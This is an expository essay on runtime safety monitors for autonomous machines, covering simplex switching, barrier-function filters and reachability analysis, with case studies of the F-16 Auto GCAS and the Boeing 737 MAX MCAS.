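Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula for how much margin the machine has left. For the car, the margin can be *h* = 12*d* − *v*², which is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. The filter lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In symbols, the rate of change of *h* must be at least −*kh*, where the designer chooses the constant *k*. For a car moving towards the wall, this works out as a limit on the acceleration *a*:

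*a* ≤ *kh*/(2*v*) − 6.

The filter then picks the permitted acceleration closest to the one the primary controller commanded. The table shows what the car would do 30 metres from the wall if the primary controller always commanded an acceleration of 3 m/s². Negative numbers mean braking.

| Speed | Simplex, ten checks a second | Filter, *k* = 1 per second | Filter, *k* = 5 per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
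| 10 m/s | +3 m/s² | +3 m/s² | +3 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | +3 m/s² | −1.5 m/s² | +3 m/s² |
| 18 m/s | +3 m/s² | −5 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 19.0 m/s | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

Simplex lets the primary controller run longer and then brakes hard. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, though a larger *k* makes it more like a switch. Hobbs and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated both methods on a similar problem.

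Researchers disagree about which method is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues write that switching can cause *chatter*, in which control flips rapidly back and forth, wearing out the machinery and annoying passengers. They write that filters eliminate this problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chatter among the weaknesses of filters, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the restriction on and off repeatedly. Either method can probably chatter if its designers tune it badly.

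Filters have other problems. For some machines, finding the smallest correction is a difficult calculation that may not finish in time, and there may be no command that satisfies every restriction. A filter can also keep a machine within its limit without the machine doing its task. *When are safety filters safe?*, a 2025 paper on barrier functions, notes that a filter can cause a deadlock, in which the machine stops making progress. It also includes an example in which the limit holds while another part of the machine's state grows without bound.

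An ordinary filter considers only the present moment, so it may permit a command that makes larger corrections necessary later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, a 2026 paper, describes a filter that also estimates how much correction future steps will need. This filter reduced total intervention by about half across 100 starting positions in a simulated collision-avoidance task. The test used a single fixed environment, so the reduction may differ elsewhere.

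Designers can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. But the blend can be unsafe even when both commands are safe. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands can send the vehicle straight into the tree.

An observer who sees the system switch to its backup can predict exactly what the machine will do next, because the backup always performs the same manoeuvre. A filter's correction is harder to predict because it depends on the primary controller's command, which the observer may not know.

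### When to hand control back

An *unlatched* system returns control to the primary controller as soon as that controller's commands pass the monitor's test again. Suppose a car must never exceed 20 m/s, its primary controller always commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², and its backup brakes at 6 m/s². If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car will brake for a tenth of a second, accelerate for two tenths, and brake again. The car stays within the limit, but it jolts its passengers more than three times a second.

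A *latched* system leaves the backup in control until the machine meets a separate condition for release. If the backup must slow the car below 18 m/s before returning control, the car brakes once every 1.2 seconds. A lower threshold would make the car brake even less often, but it would spend more time driving slower than necessary. Jäger and colleagues use a similar rule for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. Their backup returns control only when the robot is well inside a region from which it is certain to recover. The checks took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, so they added little delay.

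Sometimes the backup should keep control until the flight ends. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard calls this terminal recovery, as distinct from temporary recovery. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, before it can reach a populated one. Repeated interventions by the backup probably mean that the primary controller is faulty, and the 2017 edition advises treating them as a possible sign of this.

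### The cost of false alarms

An engineer who is unsure about the brakes might assume that they can slow the car at only 4 m/s². The limit at 30 metres then falls from 19.0 to 15.5 m/s. The lower limit could prevent a crash on a wet road, but on a dry road it will make a car travelling at 17 m/s brake hard even though the car could have gone faster and still stopped in time.

Such false alarms can outnumber real ones, because real emergencies are rare. If a car comes close to a crash once in 10,000 hours and its monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, it will raise 100 false alarms for every real one. People may then stop trusting the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, a pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues point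 out that the pilots would then lose its protection altogether. A monitor that is too cautious can therefore leave people less safe than one that intervenes later.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm they do. Lift doors that reopen for no reason waste a few seconds, but doors that fail to detect a person can injure somebody, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms from them. A false alarm that makes a car brake hard on a motorway is more dangerous because the driver behind may not expect it. The monitor's guarantee about the wall still holds, but the monitor has made the car harder for that driver to predict.

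More accurate safe sets reduce false alarms. Jäger and colleagues calculate separate safe sets for different curves in the robot's path and use several backups, since one may recover where another cannot. *Synergistic Simplex*, a 2026 paper on autonomous vehicles, describes an earlier variant in which the backup reduces unnecessary switching by sending some information to the primary controller. Sharing information this way helps only if designers can still show that the primary controller cannot interfere with the backup.

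### Does the monitor take autonomy away?

Someone who thinks autonomy reduces predictability can object that the monitor makes the machine predictable by making it less autonomous. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard describes the verified parts as working together to "limit the control authority of the complex function". If so, simplex would be an example of the trade-off between autonomy and predictability rather than a way to avoid it.

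The objection is correct about the primary controller, which loses control whenever the monitor overrides it. But the whole machine includes the monitor and the backup, which act without human approval. A test car, for example, might have a safety driver who brakes whenever the car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. If a monitor takes over that task and applies the same rule, the car acts with less human direction than before. The limit on its behaviour is the same, and possibly firmer, since the monitor does not get tired. As long as the premises of the proof hold, the car has become more autonomous without becoming less predictable in the bounded sense, which refutes the strict claim for this kind of predictability.

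This reply does not work for every design. The ASTM standard allows a person to serve as the backup, and some latched systems need a person to restore control to the primary controller. These machines depend on people when something goes wrong, so part of their predictability comes from giving up autonomy.

The monitor can also reduce the machine's options. At 30 metres and 10 m/s, it removes none of the car's normal choices, but at 19.0 m/s it leaves only full braking. The car can then do less, like the agent whose only tool is a calculator, but it acts under no more human direction than before. But an engineer chose the limit, and a very tight limit would leave the machine little to decide.

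The monitor also does not make the machine's actions inside the safe set easier to predict. At 30 metres from the wall, the car could be crawling, speeding up or already braking. Someone beside the wall can be confident that the car will not hit it, but cannot tell whether the car will stop 20 metres away or 20 centimetres away.

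## Calculating when the backup must take over

The limit of 19.0 m/s for a car 30 metres from a wall assumes that the brakes start working at once and always deliver exactly 6 m/s². Real brakes take time to respond and vary in strength, and few machines move only in a straight line. *Reachability analysis* is the general method for calculating where a machine could end up when engineers know only the range of its inputs and disturbances. A monitor uses this calculation to determine how long the primary controller may stay in charge.

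### Looking forward and looking back

The *forward reachable set* contains every state a machine could be in after a given time, under any combination of the inputs and disturbances considered. For a drone that flies at up to 20 m/s in still air, the possible positions after ten seconds form a disc with a radius of 200 metres. If the wind can add up to 5 m/s in any direction, the radius grows to 250 metres.

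Engineers can rarely calculate such a set exactly, so they approximate it. An *over-approximation* contains the whole true set and usually some extra states. An *under-approximation* leaves out part of the true set. Suppose an engineer who is unsure about the wind over-approximates by drawing a disc with a radius of 300 metres. A school 320 metres away is outside this disc, so it is also outside the true one, and the drone cannot reach it in time. An engineer who forgot the wind and drew a disc with a radius of 200 metres would wrongly conclude that a school 230 metres away was out of reach.

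Engineers call an over-approximation *sound* because it can cause false alarms but cannot miss a real danger. A failed check therefore does not prove that the danger is real. For example, the 300-metre disc covers a school 280 metres away that the drone could not actually reach.

Tests and simulations under-approximate the set of places a machine can reach. Each run shows one such place, but no number of runs can rule out others. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), gives this as a reason most simulation-based methods are not enough to verify a machine.

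The *backward reachable set* contains the states from which the machine could end up in a state the engineer wants to avoid, such as a collision, even with the best possible control. Strictly, the set covers arrival at one exact moment, and Bansal and colleagues use the word *tube* for arrival at any moment within a period. Safety analysis needs the tube, because a set calculated for the five-second mark could miss a car that hits a wall after two seconds.

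The safe set lies outside the tube, where states are safe for the period in question. An engineer may therefore make the tube too large, which makes the safe set too small, but must not make the tube too small, because the safe set could then include unsafe states.

### A car with slow, weak brakes

Suppose half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes start to work, and the brakes may be as weak as 5 m/s². The car travels 0.5*v* metres during the delay and another *v*²/(2 × 5) metres while braking. At 30 metres from the wall, the highest safe speed satisfies

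0.5*v* + *v*²/10 = 30,

which gives 15.0 m/s instead of 19.0. The weaker brakes alone would lower the limit to 17.3 m/s, and the delay alone would lower it to 16.2. The equation also assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If the primary controller might still be accelerating at 3 m/s² in that half second, the limit falls to 13.6 m/s.

Uncertainty about the brakes therefore limits the car's speed even on days when they respond at once and deliver 6 m/s². On such a day, a car travelling at 15.0 m/s would stop with more than 11 metres to spare. Better knowledge of the brakes would raise the limit, whereas a better primary controller would not. For example, if engineers could show that the delay never exceeds 0.2 seconds, the limit would rise from 15.0 to 16.3 m/s.

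### Treating the disturbance as an opponent

The worst case for the car is easy to identify, since it combines the longest delay with the weakest brakes. It is harder to identify for an aircraft in gusty wind, because the worst gust and the best manoeuvre depend on each other. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* therefore treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses the controls to try to keep the machine out of the forbidden states, and the other chooses the disturbance to try to push it in.

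Bansal and colleagues let the second player see the first player's choice at every instant and respond to it. The wind does not do this, but a guarantee that holds against such an opponent also holds against any real wind within the assumed limits.

To write this down, let *x* be the machine's state, *u* the control and *w* the disturbance, and let the function *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) describe how fast the state changes. Let *g*(*x*) be the present margin, meaning the distance to the nearest forbidden state, which is zero or negative once the machine is in one. The *value function* *V*(*τ*, *x*) is the smallest margin the machine will have at any time in the next *τ* seconds if it starts at *x* and both players play perfectly:

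*V*(*τ*, *x*) = max over *u*, min over *w*, of the smallest *g*(*x*(*s*)) for 0 ≤ *s* ≤ *τ*.

If *V* is positive, the controller can keep the machine out of the forbidden states for the next *τ* seconds, whatever the disturbance. If *V* is zero or negative, the controller cannot guarantee this, so the backup must take over before *V* reaches zero.

Nobody can try out every pair of strategies, so engineers work backwards from the end of the game. When no time is left, the value is just the present margin, so *V*(0, *x*) = *g*(*x*). Given slightly more time, the players can move the machine to a neighbouring state with a different value. The best control against the worst disturbance changes the value at the rate

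*H* = max over *u*, min over *w*, of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*),

where ∇*V* lists how much *V* changes with each state variable. The value can also never be larger than the present margin, because the present moment counts too. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, combine the two conditions in one equation, a form of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

max{∂*V*/∂*τ* − *H*, *V* − *g*} = 0.

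Neither quantity in the braces can be positive, and at every state at least one must be zero. The value therefore either changes at the rate *H* as the time allowed increases or equals the present margin.

For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall, *d*. The controller chooses how hard to press the brakes, and the opponent chooses how strong full braking is, between 5 and 6 m/s². If the car has enough time to stop, the solution is *V* = *d* − *v*²/10, the distance left when the car has stopped with its weakest brakes. The car's motion reduces *V* at a rate of *v*, and braking at 5 m/s² raises it at the same rate, so *H* is zero and allowing more time does not change the value. Setting *V* to zero at 30 metres gives 17.3 m/s, the speed limit for weak brakes without a delay. To include the delay, an engineer would need a third state variable, such as the time since the monitor gave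 the command.

The solution also gives the best control at every state, which is the one that achieves the maximum in *H*. The method therefore produces both a backup controller and its safe set, whereas the earlier calculation started from a backup chosen in advance. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest safe set that any controller could achieve the *viability kernel*. Full braking already achieves it for the car, but an aircraft whose backup can only climb may have a smaller safe set than one whose backup can also turn.

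### The cost of another dimension

Computers usually solve the equation on a grid. They store *V* at each grid point and update it in small time steps from the values at neighbouring points. With 100 points per axis, the grid has 10⁴ points for a machine with two state variables and 10¹² for one with six. At four bytes per number, the six-variable table would take four terabytes. A common model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has 13 state variables and would need 10²⁶ points.

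Engineers can sometimes avoid this by splitting a machine into smaller parts. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to do this without losing accuracy for some systems, including quadrotor models with six and ten variables. When the parts are too closely linked, an engineer can remove a variable and treat it as another disturbance, which keeps the result safe but makes it more cautious than necessary.

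Faster computers are only a partial solution, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a program that solves a standard problem with two aircraft and three variables 112 times a second on a single graphics processor, using 51 grid points per axis. It can solve a problem with four variables 61 times a second, but only with 31 points per axis. With 51 points, each solution takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times too long for a controller that acts 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods for problems with more than four variables.

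Grid solutions also contain numerical errors. For the four-variable problem, Weekly and Bayen obtained an unsafe tube about 7 per cent smaller than the one from a widely used reference program, with both programs on their default settings. The difference fell below 1 per cent once two settings were matched, including how the programs treated the edges of the grid. Both programs approach the true answer as the grid becomes finer, but at a given resolution either may underestimate the unsafe tube. An engineer who needs a sound bound should therefore add a margin.

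### Learned value functions

A neural network can replace the grid. It takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of *V*, so nobody has to store a value for every combination of variables. DeepReach, a method from 2021, trains such a network on randomly chosen states and penalises it wherever its output violates the equation. But it penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so the trained network may overestimate *V* in some places and classify unsafe states as safe. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that such approximations generally have no guarantee of correctness, and calculates provable bounds instead.

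Givens and colleagues changed the training so that most errors fall on the cautious side. Their network can only subtract from the present margin, so *V* can never exceed *g*. They also train it to keep ∂*V*/∂*τ* − *H* below zero by a safety margin, *ε*. Another part of the training makes the network less likely to classify every state as unsafe, as it did in a test without that part. If training worked perfectly, the learned value would never be above the true one or more than *ετ* below it. In a problem with two aircraft and six variables, DeepReach classified 1.2 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. The new method reduced this to 0.06 per cent.

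A larger *ε* also allows for larger errors in the model of the aircraft. When Givens and colleagues changed the aircraft's speeds without updating the filter, the collision rate stayed about the same until the change was roughly as large as *ε*. But the learned unsafe region became less accurate as *ε* grew.

Training never makes the network satisfy the equation exactly, so guaranteeing safety requires a further correction. Suppose the network violates the equation by at most *δ* at every state, and the calculation looks *T* seconds ahead. Givens and colleagues prove that every unsafe state then has a learned *V* of at most *δT*. Treating all states at or below that threshold as unsafe restores the guarantee.

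*δ* must hold at every state, but the team could only estimate it from samples. After checking 200,000 random points, they could say with 99.9 per cent confidence that violations stayed below *δ* in 99 per cent of the space they sampled. The remaining 1 per cent could contain the states that matter most. The learned tube therefore provides only statistical predictability, not a proven bound like the one for a simplex system.

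In simulation, the team started two aircraft from positions confirmed to be safe, so a perfect filter should have prevented every collision. With six variables and an opponent that used a learned worst-case strategy, the aircraft collided in 16.0 per cent of runs without a filter, 9.8 per cent with DeepReach and 7.8 per cent with the new method. With three variables, the new method reduced collisions from 21.5 to 0.4 per cent of runs.

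*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) extends learned value functions to problems with up to 80 variables. The method divides the time horizon into windows and trains a separate network for each, starting with the last. In the 80-variable problem, the networks wrongly approved about 2.1 per cent of the states from which the system would fail. The team could measure this because the problem splits into simple parts with a known solution, so a real machine with 80 variables would probably be harder.

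Another simulation involved a quadrotor, its state described by 13 variables, that had to fly through a gate. A statistical test certified 3.65 per cent of the state space as safe, with a failure rate of at most 1 in 100, while two older methods had no certifiable safe region. The percentage is low mainly because gravity or the drone's speed makes failure unavoidable from most random starting states.

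The same team put a learned filter on a small radio-controlled car. The car completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, whereas without the filter it collided three times in its first lap. This is a large improvement, but ten clean laps are too few to establish a low collision rate. A car that crashed in one lap out of four on average would complete ten laps without a crash about 6 per cent of the time.

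### Moving a whole set forward

*Set propagation* needs no grid. It starts with all the states the machine might be in now, moves the whole set forward by one time step, and repeats. Many programs describe the set as a *zonotope*, a shape with a centre *c* and a list of vectors called generators, *g*₁ to *g*ₚ. The zonotope consists of all points

*c* + *α*₁*g*₁ + … + *α*ₚ*g*ₚ, where each *α* is between −1 and 1.

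In two dimensions, two generators pointing in different directions make a parallelogram, and three make a hexagon. Zonotopes are convenient because the two most common operations are simple and exact. The program applies a linear rule of motion by multiplying the centre and every generator by the same matrix. It includes an independent source of uncertainty by adding the centres and combining the two lists of generators.

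Suppose the car's sensors show a distance of 30 metres and a speed of 15 m/s, with errors of up to 0.5 metres and 0.2 m/s. The zonotope has its centre at (30, 15) and the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.2). The car then brakes for half a second at a constant rate somewhere between 5 and 6 m/s². The calculation has two steps:

1. The car moves. The first generator stays the same, but the second becomes (−0.1, 0.2), because a car that was going faster is now closer to the wall.
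2. The brakes add a third generator, about (0.06, −0.25), because stronger braking leaves the car slower and further away.

The new centre is about (23.2, 12.25). Adding up the generators along each axis shows that the car must be 22.5 to 23.9 metres from the wall, travelling at 11.8 to 12.7 m/s.

If every step adds a generator, the list will have 122 entries after a minute. Programs therefore replace the zonotope from time to time with a simpler one that contains it. In this example, the smallest rectangle around the hexagon is about a quarter larger. The extra area consists of combinations that cannot occur, such as the shortest distance together with the lowest speed. Over many replacements these errors accumulate, which engineers call the *wrapping effect*.

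Machines that do not follow linear rules introduce another source of error. *RAZeR* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the program approximates the motion by a linear rule at each step and then enlarges the set to cover the error. Enlarging the set adds generators, so the program has to simplify it more often.

In return, set propagation can handle many more variables. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) notes that the computation required by many such techniques grows only polynomially with the number of variables, while that required by Hamilton-Jacobi methods grows exponentially. The method in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) verified a model with 578 variables in less than three seconds, while two earlier methods took about two minutes and about eleven minutes.

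Their program takes large time steps while the set is far from the forbidden states. If a check fails, it halves the step and tries again, since smaller steps give a tighter set. This let it verify a 200-variable heat model in 28 steps, where one earlier method needed 20,000. However, all their models were linear, and the program has to repeat the analysis if the safety limit changes.

In the same tests, a check on a model with 270 variables was inconclusive. One of the earlier methods produced a set too loose to prove that the system stayed within its limit, although the other two methods proved that it did. An engineer using only the looser method might have rejected a safe design or given it a stricter limit than it needed.

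Hamilton-Jacobi methods find the best possible backup and can represent a safe set of any shape, but they work only for machines with few variables. Set propagation usually checks a backup that somebody has already designed.

### In advance or on board

Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor *explicit* if it looks up a safe set that engineers calculated in advance, and *implicit* if it simulates the backup from the machine's current state. A lookup needs little computing power on board, and engineers can take weeks to calculate and check the set. But the set is valid only for the conditions they assumed. If a car starts towing a heavy trailer, they must calculate a new set, whereas a simulation only needs the new weight.

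Like the monitor in NASA's proof, a simulation checks the machine only at separate instants, so it needs small time steps or a wider margin to avoid missing a mast that a drone would hit between two checks. More seriously, an ordinary simulation follows only one course of events. For the car, engineers can simulate the worst case, with the weakest brakes and the longest delay. Where nobody knows which disturbance is worst, the monitor has to calculate how a whole set of possible states changes over time, and Jäger and colleagues warn that a small onboard computer may not finish this calculation in time.

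Designers can combine the two approaches. The larger the region they have already shown to be safe, the sooner a simulated manoeuvre reaches it, and the shorter the simulation the monitor has to run. Another compromise is Weekly and Bayen's fast solver, which can recalculate the entire table on board when conditions such as the wind change. But it works only for machines that can be described well enough with three variables, or four on a coarse grid.

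### Regions of attraction built at run time

Jäger and colleagues do the slow calculations in advance and assemble the safe set while the machine is running. For each backup controller of their delivery robot, they calculate a *region of attraction*, the states from which the backup will bring the robot back to its path without letting it stray more than a metre away. The region depends on how sharply the path bends. A single region valid for every bend would be small, because it would have to allow for the sharpest left and right turns at once.

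The team therefore divided the possible bends into ranges and calculated a region for each. They first found a small ellipse of states, near the path, from which the backup provably recovers on any bend. They then divided the other states into cells and calculated where each cell's states would lead over up to 3.5 seconds, using polynomials with error bounds, which follow curved sets better than zonotopes do. A cell passed if the whole set stayed within a metre of the path and ended in the ellipse. If it failed, the program split it and tried again, up to a fixed number of times. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each backup.

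While the robot is driving, the monitor estimates which bends it could meet as it recovers, and accepts only the cells that passed for all of those bends. A robot on a gentle left-hand bend therefore has more freedom than it would if the monitor accepted only cells that passed for every possible bend.

In 4,000 simulated runs, the team made the primary controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. The robot stayed within the one-metre limit, straying at most 0.982 metres from its path, even though the monitor checked only one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead. But the simulation used the same equations of motion as the original calculation. When the team tried the same look-ahead on the real robot, it broke the limit with every backup they tested, straying more than 11 metres in the worst case. The equations had left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration.

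With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, the real robot stayed within 0.69 metres of its path in every test on circular tracks. With half a second, each of two backups kept the robot within the limit when used alone, but the robot exceeded it three times when the monitor could switch between them. The team chose these times by experiment, so the real robot's safety depends on test results as well as the proof. A longer look-ahead also makes the backup take over earlier, which gives the primary controller less freedom. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits to the advance calculation, so that a proof could replace the tuning.

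## What the record of aircraft shows

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with software that can take control from the pilot without the pilot's approval. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a simplex system in which the pilot is the primary controller and the backup is a program that pulls the aircraft up.

### Taking over from an F-16 pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose track of which way is up, concentrate too hard on a target or black out in a tight turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's account of the system, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these had not changed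 the accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and the warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

Before take-off, the pilot of an aircraft with Auto GCAS loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software locates the aircraft on the map and works out a profile of the highest ground ahead. It also constantly calculates the path the aircraft would take in one particular manoeuvre, a roll until the wings are level followed by a pull-up at 5 g (five times the normal force of gravity). If that path would touch the profile plus a safety buffer, the computer flies the manoeuvre. It hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

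In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another F-16 called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up. The instructor told Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, that at first it was impossible to tell whether the software or the student had recovered the aircraft. They found out after the flight from a recording of the cockpit display.

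The instructor's uncertainty is understandable, since the software flies the same recovery that pilots learn in training. It has only one recovery, so anyone who knows that it has taken over can predict the next few seconds almost exactly. The main exception is when the pilot wakes up and helps. For example, the first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the software would have alone.

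### Preventing collisions comes third

The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, which puts the system's purpose last, was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

"Do no harm" means that Auto GCAS must not make a safe aircraft dangerous. A failed navigation unit might wrongly indicate that the aircraft is upside down, and a computer acting on that reading could roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground. Separate monitors therefore check the systems Auto GCAS depends on, and it will not start a recovery if one of those systems has failed. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling and when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too steep an angle to the airflow. The pilot can interrupt a recovery at any time.

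The "do not interfere" rule means that the software must not activate during landings, and that the pilot can switch it off or choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying.

These exceptions make the guarantee weaker than an ideal simplex system's. An F-16 with a failed sensor has no automatic protection against hitting the ground. But its pilot is no worse off than before the Air Force installed the software, whereas a system that acted on bad data could kill a pilot who was in no danger.

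### The 1.5-second rule

To avoid false alarms, the designers needed to know when an alert pilot would pull up anyway. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the pilots then rated their anxiety, to catch cases in which they had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

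The researchers measured the time available, which is how much longer the pilot could have waited and still just cleared the ground with the best possible recovery. They concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available. Burns said the team designed Auto GCAS to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. By then an attentive pilot would normally have pulled up, so an activation is evidence that something is wrong.

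Earlier systems used a fixed altitude instead, which cannot give the same result in every dive. At 400 knots, an aircraft in a 60-degree dive loses about 270 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one in a 10-degree dive loses about 54 metres. An altitude that suited the steep dive would cause false alarms in the shallow one.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The main reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked its familiar manoeuvre and the two chevrons on their display, which move together as a recovery approaches and so help them predict when the software will act. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot could misuse the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than before. The pilots interviewed were experienced testers of the system, so the interviews are weaker evidence of how well ordinary pilots can anticipate it.

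### What the test record and the saves can show

Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without failure, according to Shapiro. This record would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 recovery in 560 fails, if the recoveries were independent trials under ordinary service conditions. They were not fully independent, because each flight averaged about 16 recoveries, and engineers chose the conditions.

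Even on that generous assumption, the tests could not establish the reliability that commercial aviation requires. Hobbs and colleagues put the standard at no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. For very rare failures, engineers therefore have to rely on analysis and on checks of individual components.

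AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pilot counts already exceed the 10 lives the Air Force had expected to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

A count of Auto GCAS saves omits the crashes the system did not prevent. In April 2018 a pilot in the U.S. Air Force's display team blacked out during a descending half-loop. The Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the pilot began to move the controls again only about a second before impact. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Investigation* describes another fatal crash in December 2020, in which an F-16 pilot became disoriented at night while dealing with a degraded GPS signal. Either crash would count against Auto GCAS only if the system was installed, switched on and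 receiving good data.

The counts also leave out false activations and hours flown. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician who reviewed the programme in 2003, rejected an earlier study because it counted accidents without the hours flown, and he collected those hours himself. The same objection applies to a total of saves. Better evidence would be the rate of such crashes per flight hour before and after installation. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that Auto GCAS has significantly reduced this rate on military fighters, where warnings had not reduced it enough.

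Unlike a warning, which leaves the decision to the pilot, Auto GCAS acts without the pilot's approval. If LeClair and colleagues are right about the crash rate, giving the machine more authority made it easier to predict that an F-16 would not hit the ground.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX also changed an aircraft's pitch without a command from the pilots. The aircraft's larger engines affected its handling when the nose was high, so MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

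Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) traced the false activations of MCAS in the Lion Air crash to a sensor for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor read 21 degrees too high. The aircraft had a second, working sensor, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, while the pilots repeatedly used switches on their control columns to bring it back up.

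The table compares Auto GCAS with MCAS before and after the changes that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required in 2020.

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS at the time of the crashes | MCAS since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor checks | Does not act if a system it depends on has failed | Used one of the two angle-of-attack sensors | Compares both and stays off if they disagree too much |
| Repetition | Stops once the aircraft will clear the ground | Could act again five seconds after the pilots' last correction | Acts once each time the nose rises too high |
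| Override | Pilot can interrupt it or switch it off | Pilots could counter it or cut power to the stabiliser motor, but pulling back on the column did not stop it | Pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column |
| Pilots' knowledge | Training, and chevrons that show when it is about to act | Not in the pilots' manuals or training | In the manuals and in simulator training |

A limit on each action limits the total effect only if the number of actions is also limited. MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees per activation, but it could activate again as long as the sensor reading stayed high, so only the end of the stabiliser's travel limited the total movement.

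After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, but without the sensor failure or the many other alerts it would set off. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They cut power to the stabiliser motor and reached their destination, so the outcome depended heavily on who was in the cockpit.

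The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. Ethiopia's investigators (2019) found in their preliminary report that the crew also cut power to the motor. But the first officer then reported that he could not move the stabiliser by hand. Electric commands to the stabiliser later resumed, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A backup that works at one speed may fail at another, so engineers have to check it at every speed where it will be needed.

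### Design or autonomy?

MCAS and Auto GCAS both act without the pilot's approval, and Auto GCAS manoeuvres far more violently. Authority alone therefore cannot explain why MCAS proved so much more dangerous. The two systems also differ in sensor checks, repetition, override and training, which are all design choices. Comparing the two sensors would have kept MCAS inactive on both flights that crashed.

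Predictability also depended on the observer. MCAS was simple software that did not learn, and an engineer who knew the sensor readings could have predicted each of its movements. The Lion Air pilots could not, because nobody had told them it existed. Better training would have made MCAS more predictable to them without changing the software.

Bad data caused MCAS's false commands, but those commands moved the aircraft because MCAS had the authority to act without the pilots' permission. If it had needed permission, the pilots would have refused and neither crash would have happened. Some of the changes in 2020 reduced that authority by limiting MCAS to one activation at a time and keeping it weak enough for pilots to overcome. Others, such as the comparison of sensors and the new manuals, did not affect its authority. Boeing and the FAA made all these changes together, so the later record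 of the 737 MAX is not enough to separate their effects.

Two systems are also too few to show how autonomy usually affects predictability. They had different tasks and pilots, and airlines flew the 737 MAX on long schedules with passengers aboard, while Auto GCAS acts only in rare emergencies. But they do show that one automatic pitch command can be far easier for people to predict than another with similar authority.

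### Proofs about collisions in the air

Airliners carry systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA has developed a successor, ACAS X, which looks up its advice in a very large table. Computers produced the table by optimising a statistical model of encounters, so engineers cannot check its advice by reading a short list of rules.

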